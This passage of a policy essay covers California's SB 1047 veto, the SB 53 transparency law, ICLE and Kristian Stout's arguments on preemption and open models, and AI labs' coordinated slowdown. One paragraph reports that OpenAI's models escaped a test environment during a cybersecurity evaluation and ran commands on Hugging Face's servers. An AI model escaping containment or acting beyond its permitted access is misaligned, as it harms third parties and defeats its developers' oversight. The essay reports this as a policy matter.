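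This did not help Meta, whose main problem was people removing a model's safeguards for a few dollars. The final wording left it unclear whether a copy modified this way counted as a "covered model derivative". The definition included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million, so a literal reading excludes cheaply modified copies. That was probably a drafting mistake, and even under the literal reading, the original developer still had to plan tests for later modifications and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm.

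Brookings conceded that the bill would make open releases harder if a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but said this mattered only where negligence law did not already lead to the same result. Mowshowitz was less troubled. He told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped such a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

That is persuasive for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but less so for one that helps both hackers and the people defending against them. Understanding AI was unsure whether a court would let Meta count the defensive benefits in its favor. That uncertainty alone might have led a cautious company to hold back a useful model.

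Comparing a model with what was already available would have reduced that uncertainty. In its September comments, ICLE recommended NTIA's "marginal risk" test as a second-best alternative to regulating only observed harms. The test measures how much danger an open model adds beyond closed models, other technologies and the models that people can already obtain. SB 1047 had a narrower version, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find from sources other than covered models. If a rival had already published a covered model that gave the same dangerous instructions, Meta could not have relied on this exclusion and would have had to persuade a court that its own release made no material difference.

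## What happened after Newsom's veto?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but he agreed with the signatories less than the veto suggests. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of assessing the actual risks of AI systems. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

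The June letter had criticized the same threshold as confusing and unfair to whoever invested first. Newsom's complaint by itself is a reason to regulate more models, while the signatories wanted less regulation. His complaint had some merit, because the $100 million test excluded any new model that cost less to train, however dangerous. It is a weaker reason to have no law at all, since leaving the large models unregulated did nothing about the small ones.

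Newsom's objections were closest to Stout's on how people use AI. He criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or handled sensitive data, and thought it would burden "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Stout had likewise asked federal regulators in March 2024 to classify AI by its application.

Stout wanted regulators to respond mainly to harms they could observe, but Newsom wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. The signatories had also warned that California would become an outlier. Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence. The message does not mention open models, the state budget or criminal penalties, all of which had worried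 the signatories.

There is no evidence that ICLE influenced the veto. Newsom named no opponents of the bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) lists Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi as the notable ones. Newsom's overlap with Stout on applications proves little, because many critics made that argument, including the coalition that wrote to Newsom in August without ICLE.

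### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop a replacement. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had criticized SB 1047's shutdown rule; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

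The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. It considered computing power a useful threshold but thought lawmakers should combine it with other measures. It also accepted a broader range of evidence than Stout did, including experiments, simulations and the history of other industries as well as observed harms, so in its view a state could act on a well-supported forecast.

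Wiener used these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and most of it took effect in January 2026. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

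A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

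| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Financial test | $100 million in computing costs per model | $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
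| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No equivalent rule |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | No equivalent rule |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The new law also includes SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. It omits the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care and its duty to guard against harm from modified copies of a model. Those omissions removed the main reason to expect the law to discourage open releases.

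SB 53's $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for one just over the $500 million line. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation if the training run had cost $1 billion in computing. But that penalty would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can act before anyone is hurt if a company fails to publish a framework or breaks its own.

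The revenue test also changes the problem of the first investor. A fall in computing prices no longer exempts a model from the law, so two large companies that train the same model a year apart have the same duties. A startup with little revenue, however much it spends on training, has only lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about its model.

### SB 53 in 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group said the company had skipped safeguards that its framework promised at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The accusation doesn't establish a violation, but the dispute shows a weakness in the law. Companies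 write the promises that the state enforces, so vague wording can protect them.

SB 53's rules on incident reports are also weak. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) discussed the incident as a security failure at the laboratory. SB 53 requires developers to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, though a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers therefore might not have to report an escape like this one. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model acted on its own and increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

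Other lawmakers have treated SB 53 as a model. A Utah bill, HB 286, mostly mirrored it, and the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* that AI companies did not seem particularly worried. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal bill with similar transparency rules. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would also make frontier developers hire licensed outside auditors, and its audit rules were stronger than those in a bill Illinois had recently passed. Mandatory audits, which California gave up after SB 1047, had returned to the debate within two years.

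### Stout and ICLE on state AI laws

Stout took the same approach as the year before in comments dated March 14, 2025, on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. Stout wanted regulators to look for specific gaps in existing law, save their closest scrutiny for areas such as health care and critical infrastructure, and protect developers who followed recognized practices in good faith. Stout cited research on how much experts disagree about AI risk as a reason for caution, and also called for federal guidelines that would override contradictory state rules while "setting minimum transparency standards" for each category of AI application.

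SB 53 is a transparency law, so it is closer in content to this proposal than SB 1047 was. But Stout wanted the federal government to set the standards, and he wanted them to depend on what an AI system is for rather than how much computing went into it.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made the case against state rules more fully that October in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, submitted to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The comments recommended "strategic forbearance", meaning that governments should rely on existing laws while they gather evidence about AI. The argument uses the economic idea of option value. Some of a rule's costs are unrecoverable, so a regulator who waits keeps the option of writing a better rule, or none, once more is known.

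If a safety rule costs $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of preventing $300 million of harm from a danger that may not be real, adopting it now has an expected benefit of $150 million minus the cost, or $50 million. A regulator that waits a year to learn whether the danger is real can adopt the rule only if it is needed. If $60 million of the harm would occur during that year, waiting has an expected benefit of half of ($240 million − $100 million), or $70 million, so waiting is better. If $150 million would occur, the expected benefit of waiting falls to $25 million, so acting now is better. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much damage can happen before anyone learns enough to act, which was also the central disagreement about SB 1047.

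ICLE's main precedent was the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which delayed most federal safety rules for private human spaceflight so that regulators could learn from actual flights. Passengers had to receive written warnings and consent to the risks. But as ICLE noted, the Federal Aviation Administration could still license launches and enforce safety standards to protect the general public. The people SB 1047 was meant to protect were more like people living under the flight path, who had not agreed to any risk, than like the passengers. The precedent therefore supports delaying safety rules for products whose users understand the danger much more than it supports leaving bystanders without such rules.

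In its comments, ICLE proposed that Congress preempt state and local laws on the "design, development, training, and validation of AI models". It modeled the proposal on the Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. States would keep laws that apply to every technology, such as those against fraud.

ICLE argued that differing state rules multiply compliance costs. It noted that state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, and cited an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost businesses over $1 trillion in a decade. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, because privacy laws apply to a huge number of businesses and SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers. ICLE's stronger point is that a company can't practically train a separate model for each state, so one state's training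 rules can become the rules for the whole country.

ICLE listed several California AI statutes to illustrate the problem, including laws on training data and AI-generated content, but it left out SB 53, which Newsom had signed the month before. Its view of SB 53 therefore has to be inferred from its general proposal. If Congress adopted ICLE's wording, it would probably displace much of SB 53, because the law regulates how developers test their models and manage the risks. An ordinary negligence suit after an AI-assisted attack would probably survive, which fits ICLE's preference for letting courts decide liability case by case.

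The line between the two kinds of law is not clear. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) examined proposals that would spare "generally applicable" state laws and found no cases that did much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI. LawAI, a legal think tank, expected that settling the question would take years of litigation. Preemption could thus replace a patchwork of state rules with long uncertainty about which rules still applied.

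### Federal preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order indicating that the administration would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order also put political pressure on the states. Transformer reported that the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill, its first such intervention after the order.

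On March 20, 2026, the White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. In a statement published by the International Center for Law & Economics (*ICLE Scholar*, 2026), Stout welcomed its "focus on harms rather than speculative risks" and called its position on preemption defensible. Stout accepted that legislation and lawsuits would have to settle the limits of state authority, and worried that political pressure in Congress could undermine the framework's restraint.

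Federal preemption of state AI laws was still under negotiation in June 2026. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* says the White House was reportedly offering to support child-safety rules for social media and AI in exchange for overriding some of those laws. SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

### Open models and a coordinated slowdown

In his 2026 writing, Stout placed more responsibility on the AI laboratories than the 2024 letter had. The July post responded to calls to restrict Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Some observers rated K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026. The White House said Moonshot had built it partly by distillation, or training on the outputs of another company's model, in this case Anthropic's Fable.

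Stout argued that a ban on open models would not address the problem, because Moonshot had allegedly obtained outputs from Anthropic's models through deceptive use of its paid service. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company that sells access to a model can see suspicious accounts, payments and question patterns, so Stout thought it might be the least-cost avoider. He also wanted laboratories to show they could contain their own models before asking governments to restrict everyone else's.

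This reasoning doesn't cover someone who misuses an open model on a private computer, where no company can monitor them. For that case, Stout argued that open models could also help with defense, by checking for phishing and other attacks on billions of devices whose owners would never pay $200 a month for a leading proprietary model. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Kristian Stout Quoted in The Washington Post on Open-Source AI Security*, Stout likewise says that banning open models would do more harm than good, even from the standpoint of catastrophic risk. The defense argument is strongest for cyberattacks, which software can help stop, but a phishing filter offers no protection against a biological weapon.

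Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September the four largest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a plan to "pace the frontier". In the post *Tap Your Own Brakes*, Stout granted that laboratories may have good reasons to slow down, but saw an antitrust question "when they all reach for the same pedal".

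Antitrust law lets a company delay its own product, but an agreement between competitors to delay theirs may be an illegal restraint of trade. Coordination appeals to AI companies because one that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others. A law that imposed the same safety duties on every company could reduce that risk without an agreement, although Stout had opposed SB 1047, California's attempt at such a law.

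The companies instead asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Stout had seen the same danger in AI regulation in March 2024.
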